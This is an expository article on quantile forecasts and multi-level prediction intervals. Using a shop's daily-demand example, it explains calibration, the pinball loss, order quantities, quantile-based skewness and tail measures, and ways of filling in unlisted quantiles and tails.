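# Quantile forecasts and multi-level prediction intervals

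## What a set of quantile forecasts says

A quantile forecast pairs a value with a probability. If a shop's manager gives a probability of 0.75 that tomorrow's demand will be 108 units or fewer, then 108 is her forecast quantile at level 0.75. Several quantiles for the same outcome give more information than a single best guess but less than a full probability distribution. Public health agencies use quantile forecasts to prepare for surges in hospital admissions, retailers use them to plan stock, and banks call one quantile of their possible losses value at risk.

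Influenza forecasting contests in the United States used to ask for the probability of each range, or bin, on a fixed list. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that such a list was hard to draw up for COVID-19, because counts differed so much between places and weeks. Quantiles avoid this problem because the organiser fixes only the probabilities, and the forecaster supplies the values on whatever scale the outbreak has reached.

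### Distributions, quantiles and intervals

A set of quantiles summarises a predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities a forecaster assigns to all possible values of the outcome, based on the information available at the time. This distribution is usually written as a cumulative distribution function, F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | x), where Y is the outcome and x is the available information. F rises from 0 to 1 as y increases. Finding a quantile inverts F, going from a probability τ to a value of the outcome. The conditional quantile q(τ) is the smallest y for which F(y) ≥ τ, and it is called conditional because it depends on x.

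For a quantity that varies smoothly, F at the quantile equals τ exactly. For counts, it can exceed τ, because F jumps at each whole number. At around 90 units a day the jumps are too small to matter, but for a product with no sales on 60 percent of days, every quantile up to level 0.6 is zero. Such products are common. According to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page, most of the sales series in M5, a 2020 forecasting contest built on Walmart data, were sporadic in this way.

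A central prediction interval leaves equal probability below and above it. Its nominal level is the forecaster's stated probability that the outcome will fall inside it. An interval with nominal level c therefore runs from the quantile at (1 − c)/2 to the quantile at (1 + c)/2, so four intervals and a median make nine quantiles. The table gives the levels and one forecast of a shop's daily demand.

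| Forecast | Levels | Shop's demand, in units | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 | 90 | |
| 50% interval | 0.25 and 0.75 | 76 to 108 | 32 |
| 67% interval | 0.165 and 0.835 | 70 to 118 | 48 |
| 95% interval | 0.025 and 0.975 | 52 to 171 | 119 |
| 99% interval | 0.005 and 0.995 | 41 to 236 | 195 |

The M5 competition used these nine levels (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). The COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States asks for at least 23, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*.

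The shop is as likely to sell more than 90 units as 90 or fewer, if it has the stock. Demand will lie between 76 and 108 on half of all such days, between 70 and 118 on about two days in three, and between 52 and 171 on 19 days in 20. It will be above 236 on about one day in 200, and 41 or less on about one day in 200.

The nine values also divide the range of demand into ten stretches of known probability. From lowest to highest, their probabilities are 0.5, 2, 14, 8.5, 25, 25, 8.5, 14, 2 and 0.5 percent. For example, demand has a 14 percent chance of falling between 118 and 171, and a 2 percent chance of falling between 171 and 236. The forecasts don't specify how probability is distributed within each stretch. The upper stretches are longer than the matching lower ones, so this distribution has a longer upper tail.

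### Why the quantiles move with the information

Suppose the nine numbers come from the shop's whole record, with all days of the week pooled, and that the record splits as follows.

| Share of days with demand | 76 or less | 77 to 108 | Above 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| Saturday and Sunday | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| All seven days | 25% | 50% | 25% |

For someone who doesn't know what day of the week tomorrow is, the 0.75 quantile of the shop's demand is 108. For someone who knows that tomorrow is Saturday, 108 is the 0.30 quantile, and the 0.75 quantile is higher, say 143. If tomorrow is known to be a Tuesday, 108 is the 0.93 quantile, and the 0.75 quantile is lower, say 94. All of these are correct conditional quantiles of demand at the same shop, and they differ because they are conditional on different values of x.

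In a working model, x includes much more than the weekday. *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (Ziel, 2021) models the sales of each Walmart product as a distribution whose parameters depend on recent sales, sales a year earlier, the day of the week, the item and the store. A change in any of these can shift all nine quantiles, and by different amounts, because the distribution's centre and spread have separate equations.

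More information should improve a forecast if the method is correctly specified, meaning that it turns the information into the right conditional distribution. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) shows that, under this condition, value-at-risk forecasts based on more information lead on average to a smaller expected shortfall, which is the mean loss on days when losses exceed the quantile. This improvement is not guaranteed if the model handles a new variable incorrectly.

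### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Ideally, the predictive distribution would equal the true one. But we never observe the true distribution of tomorrow's demand, only the single value that occurs. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecast-scoring software, therefore follows *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) and looks at two properties that we can assess from data.

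Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events with a declared probability p should occur with relative frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). For quantiles and intervals, this frequency is called coverage, the share of outcomes at or below a quantile or inside an interval. A calibrated 95% interval contains 95% of outcomes in the long run, and the other 5% are misses. An interval can have correct coverage even if its two ends are wrong. If 40% of outcomes fell below the shop's 50% interval and 10% above it, the interval would still cover half of them, but both of its quantiles would be badly placed.

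Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. It depends only on the forecast, so anyone can compute it before the outcome is known, as in the last column of the first table. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If a manager states a 99% interval of 89 to 91 units, the interval is extremely sharp, but the outcome will nearly always fall outside it.

Calibration alone is also of little use. Suppose a forecaster ignores the calendar and issues the same nine numbers every morning, each a quantile of the pooled record. Over a year, half of all outcomes fall between 76 and 108, a quarter fall above 108, and the other levels are also correct, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated by the test of overall coverage. But the 50% interval contains 58% of weekday outcomes and only 30% of weekend ones, and weekend demand exceeds the stated 0.75 quantile on seven days out of ten. The forecast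 doesn't help the manager decide how much more to order for Saturday than for Tuesday.

A second forecaster, who accounts for the day of the week, gives a 50% interval of 71 to 94 for weekdays and 105 to 143 for weekend days. If each is correct for its kind of day, the two intervals together also cover half of all outcomes, and their average width over the week is about 27 units, compared with 32 for the pooled interval. The weekend interval is wider than the pooled one, at 38 units, because weekend demand is harder to predict.

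Weather forecasting offers a standard example of the same contrast. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a "climatological" system, which uses only long-run averages, with an idealised weather model that makes perfect use of current observations. Both pass the usual check of overall calibration, and the paper attributes their difference in sharpness purely to the information they condition on.

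Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery therefore proposed making the predictive distribution as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They offered this rule as a conjecture. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a proof for forecasts that satisfy a stricter condition, autocalibration. A forecast is autocalibrated if the outcomes that follow any given forecast distribution are distributed in that way. Among autocalibrated forecasts, the sharpest also has the lowest expected loss. Both of the shop's forecasters can meet the condition (the first trivially, by issuing only one distribution), so the second is better on this criterion.

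### The pinball loss

A request for "a forecast" of demand does not specify which feature of the distribution to report, and an error measure that doesn't match the feature reported can favour the wrong forecaster. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price with three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always stated the true conditional mean, while the "pessimist" stated 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favours the median, which was less than half the mean in this skewed distribution. A forecaster who stated the median scored 0.86.

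For a quantile at level τ the matching measure is the pinball loss. If the forecast is q and the outcome y, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) when the outcome is at or above the forecast, and
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) when the outcome is below it.

The shop's 0.75 quantile is 108. If demand turns out to be 120, the forecast is 12 units too low and the loss is 0.75 × 12 = 9. If demand is 96, the forecast is 12 units too high and the loss is 0.25 × 12 = 3. At this level, the loss is three times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high by the same amount. At level 0.5, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

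These weights make the true quantile the best thing to state. Imagine raising the stated value q by one small unit. If the outcome lies at or below q, which happens with probability F(q), the forecast moves further away and the loss grows by 1 − τ. If the outcome lies above q, which happens with probability 1 − F(q), the forecast moves closer and the loss shrinks by τ. The expected change is

(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

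Raising the forecast lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile. For the shop at level 0.75, raising the forecast from 90 lowers the expected loss at a rate of 0.25 per unit, because F(90) = 0.5. Raising it from 118 increases the expected loss at a rate of 0.085 per unit, because F(118) = 0.835. The minimum is at 108. If no probability lies between two neighbouring values, F can equal τ across the whole gap, and every forecast in the gap then has the same expected loss.

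Gneiting traces the result to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer, and it underlies quantile regression, the standard statistical method for estimating quantiles from data. The true quantile is also the best forecast under some other losses. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) reviews proofs that, under mild conditions, all such losses have the pinball form after a non-decreasing transformation of the scale. One can therefore score the logarithm of demand instead of demand itself, and the best forecast is still the same quantile. This does not work for the mean, because the mean of the logarithm differs from the logarithm of the mean.

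### From a quantile to an order

The asymmetric weights have a direct commercial meaning. Suppose that the shop must order its stock the evening before and cannot sell leftovers later. Each unit of demand that it fails to meet costs it 3 euros in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs it 1 euro. An order of 108 then costs 36 euros if demand is 120 and 12 euros if demand is 96. Both figures are exactly four times the pinball losses worked out above, and four is the sum of the two unit costs. Choosing the order with the lowest expected cost is therefore the same problem as choosing the forecast with the lowest expected pinball loss, at the level

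τ = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost).

Here that level is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and the best order is 108 units. The median, 90, would be best only if shortage and surplus cost the same. If running out costs 39 times as much as a leftover, as it might with a medicine, the level is 0.975 and the best order is 171. If it costs 199 times as much, the level is 0.995 and the best order is 236. A product that takes up shelf space after its promotion ends has a high surplus cost, and its best order may well be below the median.

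The formula requires quantiles of demand, but a shop's till records only sales. Ziel notes that a product can show zero sales on a day when customers wanted it, because it was out of stock or misplaced in the store. If a shop often sells out, a forecaster who uses only sales data will tend to set the upper quantiles too low, and orders based on those quantiles will prolong the shortages.

A buyer with known, fixed costs needs only one quantile, but a published set can serve many buyers with different costs if it includes the quantile each one needs. A shop whose shortages cost nine times as much as its leftovers needs the 0.9 quantile, which is not among the nine published. The shop can tell from the set only that its best order is between 118 and 171 units.

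## Reading the shape of a distribution from its quantiles

The nine quantiles show where the predictive distribution is centred, how widely it spreads, whether one side is longer than the other, and how heavy its tails are, meaning how much probability lies far from the centre. Working these out takes only subtraction and division.

### Centre and spread

The centre is the median, 90 units for the shop. It stays at 90 however large demand becomes on the busiest days.

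The width of the 50% interval, called the interquartile range, measures the spread of the distribution, or how much ordinary days differ from one another. The shop's is 32 units, about 36 percent of the median. It also serves as a reference for judging the widths of the wider intervals.

### Asymmetry at each level

To find out whether one side is longer, measure the distance from the median to each end of an interval. The quantile skewness turns the two distances into one number:

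(upper + lower − 2 × median) / (upper − lower).

The numerator is the upper distance minus the lower distance, and the denominator is their sum. The result is 0 if the ends are equally far from the median, and approaches 1 if nearly all the width lies above the median. A negative value means the lower side is longer. For the shop's 95% interval, the result is (171 + 52 − 180) / 119 = 0.36.

| Interval | Median to lower end | Median to upper end | Width | Quantile skewness |
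|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 18 | 32 | 0.13 |
| 67% | 20 | 28 | 48 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 38 | 81 | 119 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 49 | 146 | 195 | 0.50 |

Adding 1 to the skewness and halving the result gives the share of the width that lies above the median. At the 99% level, that share is 75 percent. Guvenen, Karahan and colleagues (2015) interpret the measure the same way in *What Do Data on Millions of U.S. Workers Reveal about Life-Cycle Earnings*, which uses American social security records to study how men's earnings changed over five years. For one group of well-paid workers aged 45 to 54, the skewness between the 10th and 90th percentiles was −0.44, so only 28 percent of the width lay above the median, and large falls in pay extended much further than large rises.

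Several statisticians have a claim to the formula. The version with quartiles, the ends of the 50% interval, is usually named after Arthur Bowley, who published it in a 1920 textbook. Udny Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* divides the same numerator by half the interquartile range, so its maximum is 2 instead of 1. In 1923 the psychologist Truman Kelley used the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the quartiles. According to *Kelley’s coefficients of skewness using R* (Moral de la Rubia, 2024), Kelley's own index had no denominator and the opposite sign, so a negative value meant a long upper side. Economists who report "Kelley skewness" today, including Guvenen and colleagues, mean the scaled version with the modern sign. For the general formula at any level, *Mean skewness measures* (2019) credits David and Johnson (1956), while other authors credit Hinkley (1975). Because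 versions differ in scale and sign, comparing published values requires checking the formula as well as the name.

The level matters at least as much. The shop's distribution looks nearly symmetric at 50% and strongly skewed at 99%, and both readings are correct for their part of the distribution. Rounding affects the inner levels more. The forecaster rounded the quantiles to whole units, so the numerator can be off by as much as 2, which would change the skewness by 0.06 at 50% but only 0.01 at 99%.

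For products that sell slowly, the sign of the skewness can depend on the level. Von Hippel (2010), in *Skewness*, gives the example of a binomial distribution with ten trials and a success probability of 0.09. This could describe sales to ten regular customers who each buy one unit with that probability. The distribution clearly has a long upper tail, but its median is 1 and its quartiles are 0 and 1, so the quartile skewness is −1, the lowest possible value. At the shop's other three levels, the same distribution gives 0, 0.33 and 0.50. The negative value comes from the coarseness of the counts. When an interval is only one or two units wide, it is better to look at the quantiles themselves.

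In 1984, Groeneveld and Meeden avoided choosing a level by integrating the numerator and the denominator over all levels. The result is the mean minus the median, divided by the average distance from the median. This measure is convenient for a fully specified distribution, but it needs the mean, which the nine quantiles don't supply. Combining the levels would also hide the rise from 0.13 to 0.50, which is the most useful thing the shop can learn about its asymmetry.

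### What the asymmetry means for stock

Von Hippel notes that right skewness is common when a quantity has a lower limit but no upper one. Demand can't fall below zero, but a heatwave or a competitor's closure can double it. The extra stock needed to guard against running out therefore rises quickly. Increasing the order from 90 to 108 units raises the shop's chance of meeting all demand from 50 to 75 percent, but going from 97.5 to 99.5 percent takes 65 more units.

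Suppose the manager looks only at the median and the 50% interval, sees that the interval is almost symmetric around the median, and assumes a normal distribution. The 50% interval of a normal distribution is 1.349 standard deviations wide, so she calculates a standard deviation of 32 / 1.349 = 23.7 units. For a 99.5 percent chance of meeting all demand, she would then order 90 + 2.576 × 23.7 = 151 units. But in the forecast, the 0.835 quantile is 118 and the 0.975 quantile is 171. The chance that demand exceeds 151 is therefore between 2.5 and 16.5 percent, at least five times the 0.5 percent she planned for.

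### Tail weight from ratios of widths

Heavier tails make the intervals widen faster as their nominal level rises. The ratio of two interval widths has no units, so it can be compared with the same ratio for a familiar distribution. The shop's 95% interval is 119 / 32 = 3.72 times as wide as its 50% interval. For a normal distribution, the ratio is 1.960 / 0.674 = 2.91.

The table gives this and two other ratios for four symmetric distributions. In the uniform distribution, all values in a range are equally likely. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom has a rounded peak and tails that fall off much more slowly, as a power of the distance from the centre.

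| Distribution | 67% / 50% | 95% / 50% | 99% / 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.34 | 1.90 | 1.04 |
| Normal | 1.44 | 2.91 | 1.31 |
| Laplace | 1.60 | 4.32 | 1.54 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.52 | 4.16 | 1.84 |
| Shop, whole interval | 1.50 | 3.72 | 1.64 |
| Shop, above the median | 1.56 | 4.50 | 1.80 |
| Shop, below the median | 1.43 | 2.71 | 1.29 |

The Laplace has heavier tails than the t if we compare the ratio of the 95% interval's width to the 50% interval's, but much lighter tails if we compare the ratio of 99% to 95%. A ratio can be large because the outer interval is wide or because the inner one is narrow. The Laplace has so much probability near its peak that its 50% interval is narrow, which raises the first ratio. The second ratio does not use the 50% interval. If both distributions have a 50% interval 1 unit wide, the 95% interval is 4.32 units wide for the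 Laplace and 4.16 for the t, but the 99% interval is 6.64 for the Laplace and 7.64 for the t. If a forecaster published only the 50% and 95% intervals, readers could not tell these tails apart.

The gap continues to grow further out. For the Laplace, the half-width of an interval with nominal level c is proportional to −ln(1 − c), so each tenfold cut in the probability outside the interval adds the same amount to the half-width. For the t with 3 degrees of freedom, each tenfold cut eventually multiplies the half-width by about 2.15, the cube root of 10.

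The shop's distribution is skewed, so its whole-interval ratios mix two different tails. The last two rows separate the tails by using ratios of distances from the median, which are 81 / 18 and 146 / 81 above it and 38 / 14 and 49 / 38 below it. (For a symmetric distribution, these one-sided ratios equal the ordinary ones.) The shop's demand is much like a normal distribution below the median, but its ratios above the median are close to those of the t, so the whole-interval ratio of 3.72 describes neither side well.

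The ratio of the 95% width to the 50% width is named after Crow and Siddiqui, who used it in 1967. Guvenen and colleagues calculated it for two-year changes in pay, using survey data from 1999 to 2013. The ratio was 6.83 for annual earnings and 5.59 for hourly wages. Both values are well above any in the table, so most people's pay changed little while a few people had very large changes.

Kim and White (2003), in *On More Robust Estimation of Skewness and Kurtosis*, set this ratio beside two other measures of tail weight:

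- Moors (1988) used octiles, which cut a distribution into eight equally likely parts. He added the distance between the first and third octiles to the distance between the fifth and seventh, and divided by the interquartile range. A normal distribution gives 1.23.
- Hogg (1972, 1974) took the average of the highest 5 percent of values minus the average of the lowest 5 percent, and divided by the same difference for the upper and lower halves. A normal distribution gives 2.59.

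The shop's nine quantiles are not enough to calculate either Moors's measure or Hogg's. Moors's uses quantiles at levels such as 0.125 and 0.375, which are not in the set. Hogg's uses averages over whole tails, including values beyond the outermost quantiles.

Kurtosis, the conventional measure of tail weight, averages the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean. Kim and White showed that a single outlier can distort it badly. They drew samples from four distributions and added one outlier to each sample, scaled to match the S&P 500 share index's 20.41 percent fall in the crash of 1987. The true kurtosis was between 0 and 6, on a scale where a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0, but typical estimates from samples of about 1,000 values were between 150 and 300. The outlier didn't affect Moors's measure, and it affected the Crow–Siddiqui ratio only in samples of 50, where the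 0.025 quantile could be the outlier itself. After applying the quantile measures to the index's daily returns, Kim and White concluded that economists might have accepted too readily that share returns have negative skewness and heavy tails.

This resistance to outliers is a drawback for a forecaster who cares about extremes. The shop's ratios would be the same whether demand on the busiest day in 200 was 240 units or 2,400.

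### Changing the scale

Forecasters often work with the logarithm of demand, or convert units into crates or euros. If the transformation is always increasing, they can get the new quantiles by transforming the old ones. The 0.975 quantile of demand is 171, so the 0.975 quantile of its natural logarithm is ln 171 = 5.14, and taking the exponential gives 171 again. An interval keeps its nominal level because the same outcomes fall inside it on either scale.

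A decreasing transformation turns the quantile at level p into the quantile at level 1 − p. If the shop orders 118 units, its balance at closing time is 118 minus demand, and a negative balance means unmet demand. The 0.975 quantile of demand, 171, therefore gives the 0.025 quantile of the balance, 118 − 171 = −53.

Changing the units or adding a constant doesn't affect the quantile skewness or the width ratios. Counting in crates of 12, for example, divides every distance by 12, and the factor cancels when one distance is divided by another. Taking logarithms does change the shape, because it turns equal ratios into equal distances. In units, 171 is much further than 52 from the median of 90. But 171 is 1.9 times the median, and the median is 1.73 times 52, so the two distances are nearly equal on a logarithmic scale.

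| Interval | Skewness in units | Skewness in logarithms | Skewness in units if demand were lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 67% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The last column shows how much of the rising skewness comes from the scale alone. It gives the skewness of a lognormal distribution with the same median and the same 50% width in logarithms as the shop's forecast. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm has a normal distribution, so this distribution is symmetric in logarithms, but its skewness in units still rises from 0.09 to 0.32. The forecast's skewness rises further, so its upper tail is longer than the lognormal's. The forecast's 0.995 quantile is 236 units, compared with 176 for the lognormal. The forecast's width ratios in logarithms, 3.39 for 95% to 50% and 1.47 for 99% to 95%, are also above the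 normal values of 2.91 and 1.31.

Checking symmetry after a transformation was one of the first uses of the general skewness formula. Moral de la Rubia reports that Hinkley applied it in 1975 to data he had changed with a power transformation, a family that includes the square root and the logarithm. A shortcut for logarithms is that the skewness after the transformation is zero exactly when the upper quantile times the lower one equals the square of the median. For the shop, the squared median is 8,100, and the products rise from 8,208 at 50% to 9,676 at 99%.

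A more symmetric scale can make a model easier to fit, but von Hippel warns that conclusions about a transformed variable may not apply to the original. The shop buys and stores units, so the skewness in units determines how much extra stock it needs. The logarithm is also undefined if a lower quantile is zero, as it is for many slow-selling products, though a square root still works.

### Comparing shapes

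Two forecasts can have different medians and widths but the same shape. Their shapes can be compared by subtracting the median from each quantile and dividing by the width of the 50% interval. For the shop, the upper ends of the four intervals become 0.56, 0.88, 2.53 and 4.56, and the lower ends become −0.44, −0.63, −1.19 and −1.53. For a normal distribution, the ends are ±0.50, ±0.72, ±1.45 and ±1.91. The comparison works only if both forecasts use the same levels and scale, because changing either one changes the skewness and width ratios.

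Suppose the shop plans a promotion and the forecaster raises every quantile by 20 percent. The median becomes 108 and the 99% interval becomes about 49 to 283. The forecaster now expects a busier day, with proportionally more uncertainty, but all the standardised values stay the same, so the distribution keeps its shape.

Suppose a storm warning leads her to raise only the two highest quantiles, from 171 to 190 and from 236 to 300, because a few customers may stock up heavily. The median and the 50% interval don't change, so a manager who follows only those would miss the revision. The skewness rises from 0.36 to 0.45 at 95% and from 0.50 to 0.62 at 99%.

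A change in skewness can come from either side of the distribution, so it helps to track the two distances separately. Guvenen and colleagues did this for the earnings changes of workers at different ages. Skewness became more negative with age throughout, but the reason changed at about 45. Before then, both sides became shorter for most workers, and the upper side shrank more, so large rises became rarer. After 45, the upper side kept shrinking, while the lower side grew longer for workers with above-median earnings, as large falls became more likely. For the highest earners, however, the upper side did not shrink with age.

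The same measures can track how the shape of a forecast distribution changes from day to day. In *Modeling autoregressive conditional skewness and kurtosis with multi-quantile CAViaR*, Manganelli, White and Kim model several quantiles of a series jointly, then compute skewness and tail weight from the quantiles forecast for each date.

Economists sometimes use "asymmetric" to describe how a distribution changes over time. In *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026) call tail risk asymmetric when one tail moves more over time than the other. They compare the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of predictive distributions for 116 American economic series from 1973 to 2023. The lower tail of durable goods consumption swings widely, while spending on food is more stable. This kind of asymmetry doesn't require skewness on any single date. For example, the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles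 of economic growth might be 0, 2 and 4 percent in a good year, and −4, 0 and 4 percent in a bad one. Both forecasts are symmetric around their medians, but the lower quantile has fallen by four points and the upper one has not moved, because the centre fell as the spread grew. Caldara and colleagues build their model around this combination.

### Common misreadings

The values in the shop's 95% interval are not equally likely, though people often read intervals that way. The 50% interval covers only 27 percent of the 95% interval's length but holds more than half of its probability. Demand between 118 and 171 makes up 53 of the 95% interval's 119 units, but the forecast gives it a probability of 14 percent. If every value in the interval were equally likely, that probability would be 42 percent. A planner who prepares equally for every value will therefore spend too much on the upper end.

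Another mistake is to take the middle of an interval for the median. The midpoints of the shop's four intervals are 92, 94, 111.5 and 138.5, but the forecast's median is 90. The gap between midpoint and median is half the interval's width times its quantile skewness, so it is largest for wide, skewed intervals. Kelley's 1923 index was this gap, with the sign reversed, for the interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If a supplier hears only that demand will be "between 41 and 236" and delivers 138 units as a typical day's stock, the shop will have leftovers on at least 83 percent of days. Writing the interval as 138.5 ± 97.5 encourages this error. If the median is missing and the quantity is likely to be right-skewed, the square root of the product of the two ends is usually a better guess than the midpoint. For the shop's 99% interval, it is 98.

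The third misreading is to convert an interval's width into a standard deviation without checking that the distribution is normal. In a normal distribution, about 68 percent of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean, so half the width of a 67% interval is close to the standard deviation. Dividing the widths of the shop's four intervals by the corresponding widths for a standard normal distribution (1.349, 1.948, 3.920 and 5.152) gives 23.7, 24.6, 30.4 and 37.9 units. The disagreement is evidence that the shop's distribution isn't normal, and none of the four numbers has to be the true standard deviation.

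Even the correct standard deviation can mislead a reader who takes it for the size of a typical deviation. Guvenen and colleagues examined one-year earnings changes for 1997–98, which had a standard deviation of 0.51 on a logarithmic scale. Earnings changed by less than about 5 percent for 31 percent of workers, compared with 8 percent in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Changes of more than three standard deviations affected 2.4 percent of workers, about nine times the share in the normal distribution.

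## Filling in what the listed quantiles leave out

Many distributions share the shop's nine quantiles. In all of them, demand has a 14 percent chance of falling between 118 and 171 units, but that probability can be spread in any way within the range. Anyone who needs an unlisted number, such as the 0.9 quantile or the mean, has to add an assumption.

### Peaks, means and extremes

If the 14 percent is spread evenly over the 53 units from 118 to 171, each unit has a probability of 0.26 percent. This is well below the 0.85 percent per unit between 108 and 118, so the distribution appears to decline steadily above the median. But the nine quantiles would be the same if many Saturdays were alike and half of the 14 percent fell between 125 and 132. The probability there would be 1 percent per unit, and the distribution would have a second peak.

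The listed quantiles also leave the mean uncertain. The mean is smallest if the probability in each stretch sits at its lower end and largest if it sits at the upper end. If demand above 236 averages 250, the mean can be anywhere between 86 and 107 units, and spreading the probability evenly within each stretch puts it at 96.4. If demand above 236 averages 1,000 instead, all nine quantiles stay the same, but the mean rises by 0.005 × 750 = 3.75 units. The mean has no upper limit without an assumption about the top 0.5 percent.

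Some decisions don't depend on how high demand goes on the busiest days. If being a unit short costs 199 times as much as having a unit left over, the best order is the 0.995 quantile, 236 units, regardless. But the expected cost of running out does depend on it. If demand on the busiest 0.5% of days averages 250 units, expected unmet demand is 0.005 × 14 = 0.07 units a day. If it averages 1,000, expected unmet demand is 0.005 × 764 = 3.82 units a day. At 199 euros a unit, that is about 14 or 760 euros a day. A manager deciding whether to pay for an emergency delivery service needs to know which case applies, and she can't work that out from the quantiles.

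### Between the listed levels

The simplest way to fill a gap is linear interpolation of the quantile function, which joins neighbouring quantiles with straight lines and so assumes that probability is spread evenly between them. The shop whose shortages cost nine times as much as its leftovers needs the 0.9 quantile. Level 0.9 is 0.065 / 0.14 = 46.4 percent of the way from level 0.835 to level 0.975, so interpolation gives 118 + 0.464 × 53, or about 143 units.

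This estimate of the 0.9 quantile is probably too high. Spreading the 14 percent evenly keeps the probability at 0.26 percent per unit all the way to 171, where it drops to 0.03 percent. If the distribution thinned out gradually, more of the 14 percent would lie near 118, and the 0.9 quantile would be lower. The estimate also depends on the scale, since interpolating the logarithm of demand gives 140.

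A spline joins the points with a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. An ordinary cubic spline through the shop's nine points bends so sharply to meet the last two that it puts the 0.9 quantile at about 90 units, far below the 0.835 quantile, even though a higher quantile can't be smaller. A monotone spline prevents this by restricting the slopes so that the curve never falls. One common version puts the 0.9 quantile at 131. Others choose the slopes differently and give somewhat different answers, because the nine points don't determine how smooth the true curve is. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in *Vulnerable Growth*, mention splines as an alternative to their method and note that making them monotone and smooth requires additional modelling choices.

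The order for this shop therefore depends on the method used to fill in the unlisted quantiles. One method gives 143 units and another gives 131, although both match all the quantiles the forecaster listed.

### Beyond the outermost levels

Interpolation at least has a known quantile on each side. Above 236 there is only one, and the assumption does all the work.

With an exponential tail, the probability that demand exceeds a given level falls by the same factor for each equal increase in that level. In the shop's forecast, the probability falls from 2.5 percent at 171 units to 0.5 percent at 236, a factor of five. Another 65 units would reduce it by the same factor, to 0.1 percent, so the 0.999 quantile would be 301. When demand exceeded 236 units, it would average 276.

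The stated quantiles suggest that this exponential tail is too light. The tail probability falls by a factor of 6.6 over the 53 units from 118 to 171, but only by a factor of five over the next 65 units. In an exponential tail, the proportional rate of decline would be constant rather than slowing.

Extreme value theory offers a more flexible form. For most of the continuous distributions used in practice, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold u come closer to a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. Its formula is

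P(Y > u + z | Y > u) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, the tail has a finite end. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. If ξ is positive, the tail falls off as a power of the distance, and if ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite.

With a threshold of 118, the shop's two highest quantiles determine both parameters, giving ξ = 0.21. But the theory applies to high thresholds, and demand exceeds 118 on one day in six. A forecaster who doubts that the tail has reached its final shape by that point might prefer another value of ξ. The table shows what several assumptions imply. All except the first use the shop's quantiles of 171 and 236.

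| Assumption about the upper tail | 0.999 quantile | Average demand above 236 |
|---|---|---|
| No demand above the last quantile | 236 | 236 |
| Normal | 290 | 269 |
| Exponential | 301 | 276 |
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 0.21 | 327 | 296 |
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 0.5 | 381 | 354 |

The last four rows differ by 91 units at the 0.999 quantile. The nine quantiles aren't enough to determine which row is right, although the 0.835 quantile is evidence for the fourth if the tail starts there. A forecaster with the shop's past data can do better than a reader with only the published quantiles, because she can estimate ξ from the busiest days.

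### Fitting one curve to everything

Another approach is to choose a family of distributions and find the member whose quantiles are closest to the stated ones. This fills the gaps and the tails in one step, and gives a smooth density from which the mean or any other quantity can be calculated. But the family's shape determines everything the stated quantiles leave open, and if the family has fewer parameters than there are stated quantiles, the fitted curve will usually miss some of those quantiles.

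The best-known example comes from economics. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone studied how the risk of a recession depends on financial conditions, using American data from 1973 onwards and a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago index that combines 105 measures of financial activity. Their method, now known as growth-at-risk, has two steps.

They first estimate a separate quantile regression for each level, predicting that quantile of future growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a linear function of current growth and the financial index. Then, for each quarter, they fit a skewed t distribution to the predicted 5, 25, 75 and 95 percent quantiles. This is Student's t with an extra parameter that lets one side be longer than the other. They choose its four parameters (location, scale, skewness and tail weight) to minimise the sum of squared differences between its quantiles and the four predicted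 ones. Fitting four parameters to four quantiles leaves no information for testing whether the skewed t family is suitable.

Adrian and colleagues fitted a skewed t distribution to the estimated quantiles because the quantiles are noisy and therefore hard to turn directly into a density. They found that the lower quantiles fall sharply when financial conditions tighten, while the upper quantiles hardly move. This result comes from the regressions alone. They also found that the fitted distributions are close to symmetric in expansions and have a long lower side in recessions, which depends on the skewed t as well as the regressions. So does their estimate of expected shortfall, the average growth rate in the worst 5 percent of cases, because all of those cases lie below the lowest quantile they fitted.

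### The objection about hidden peaks

A skewed t distribution has only one peak. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, argue that this can hide an important feature of the forecast. If the economy may either avoid a crisis or fall into one, the distribution of growth could have a peak for each outcome. A single-peaked curve would show the crisis peak only as a long lower tail.

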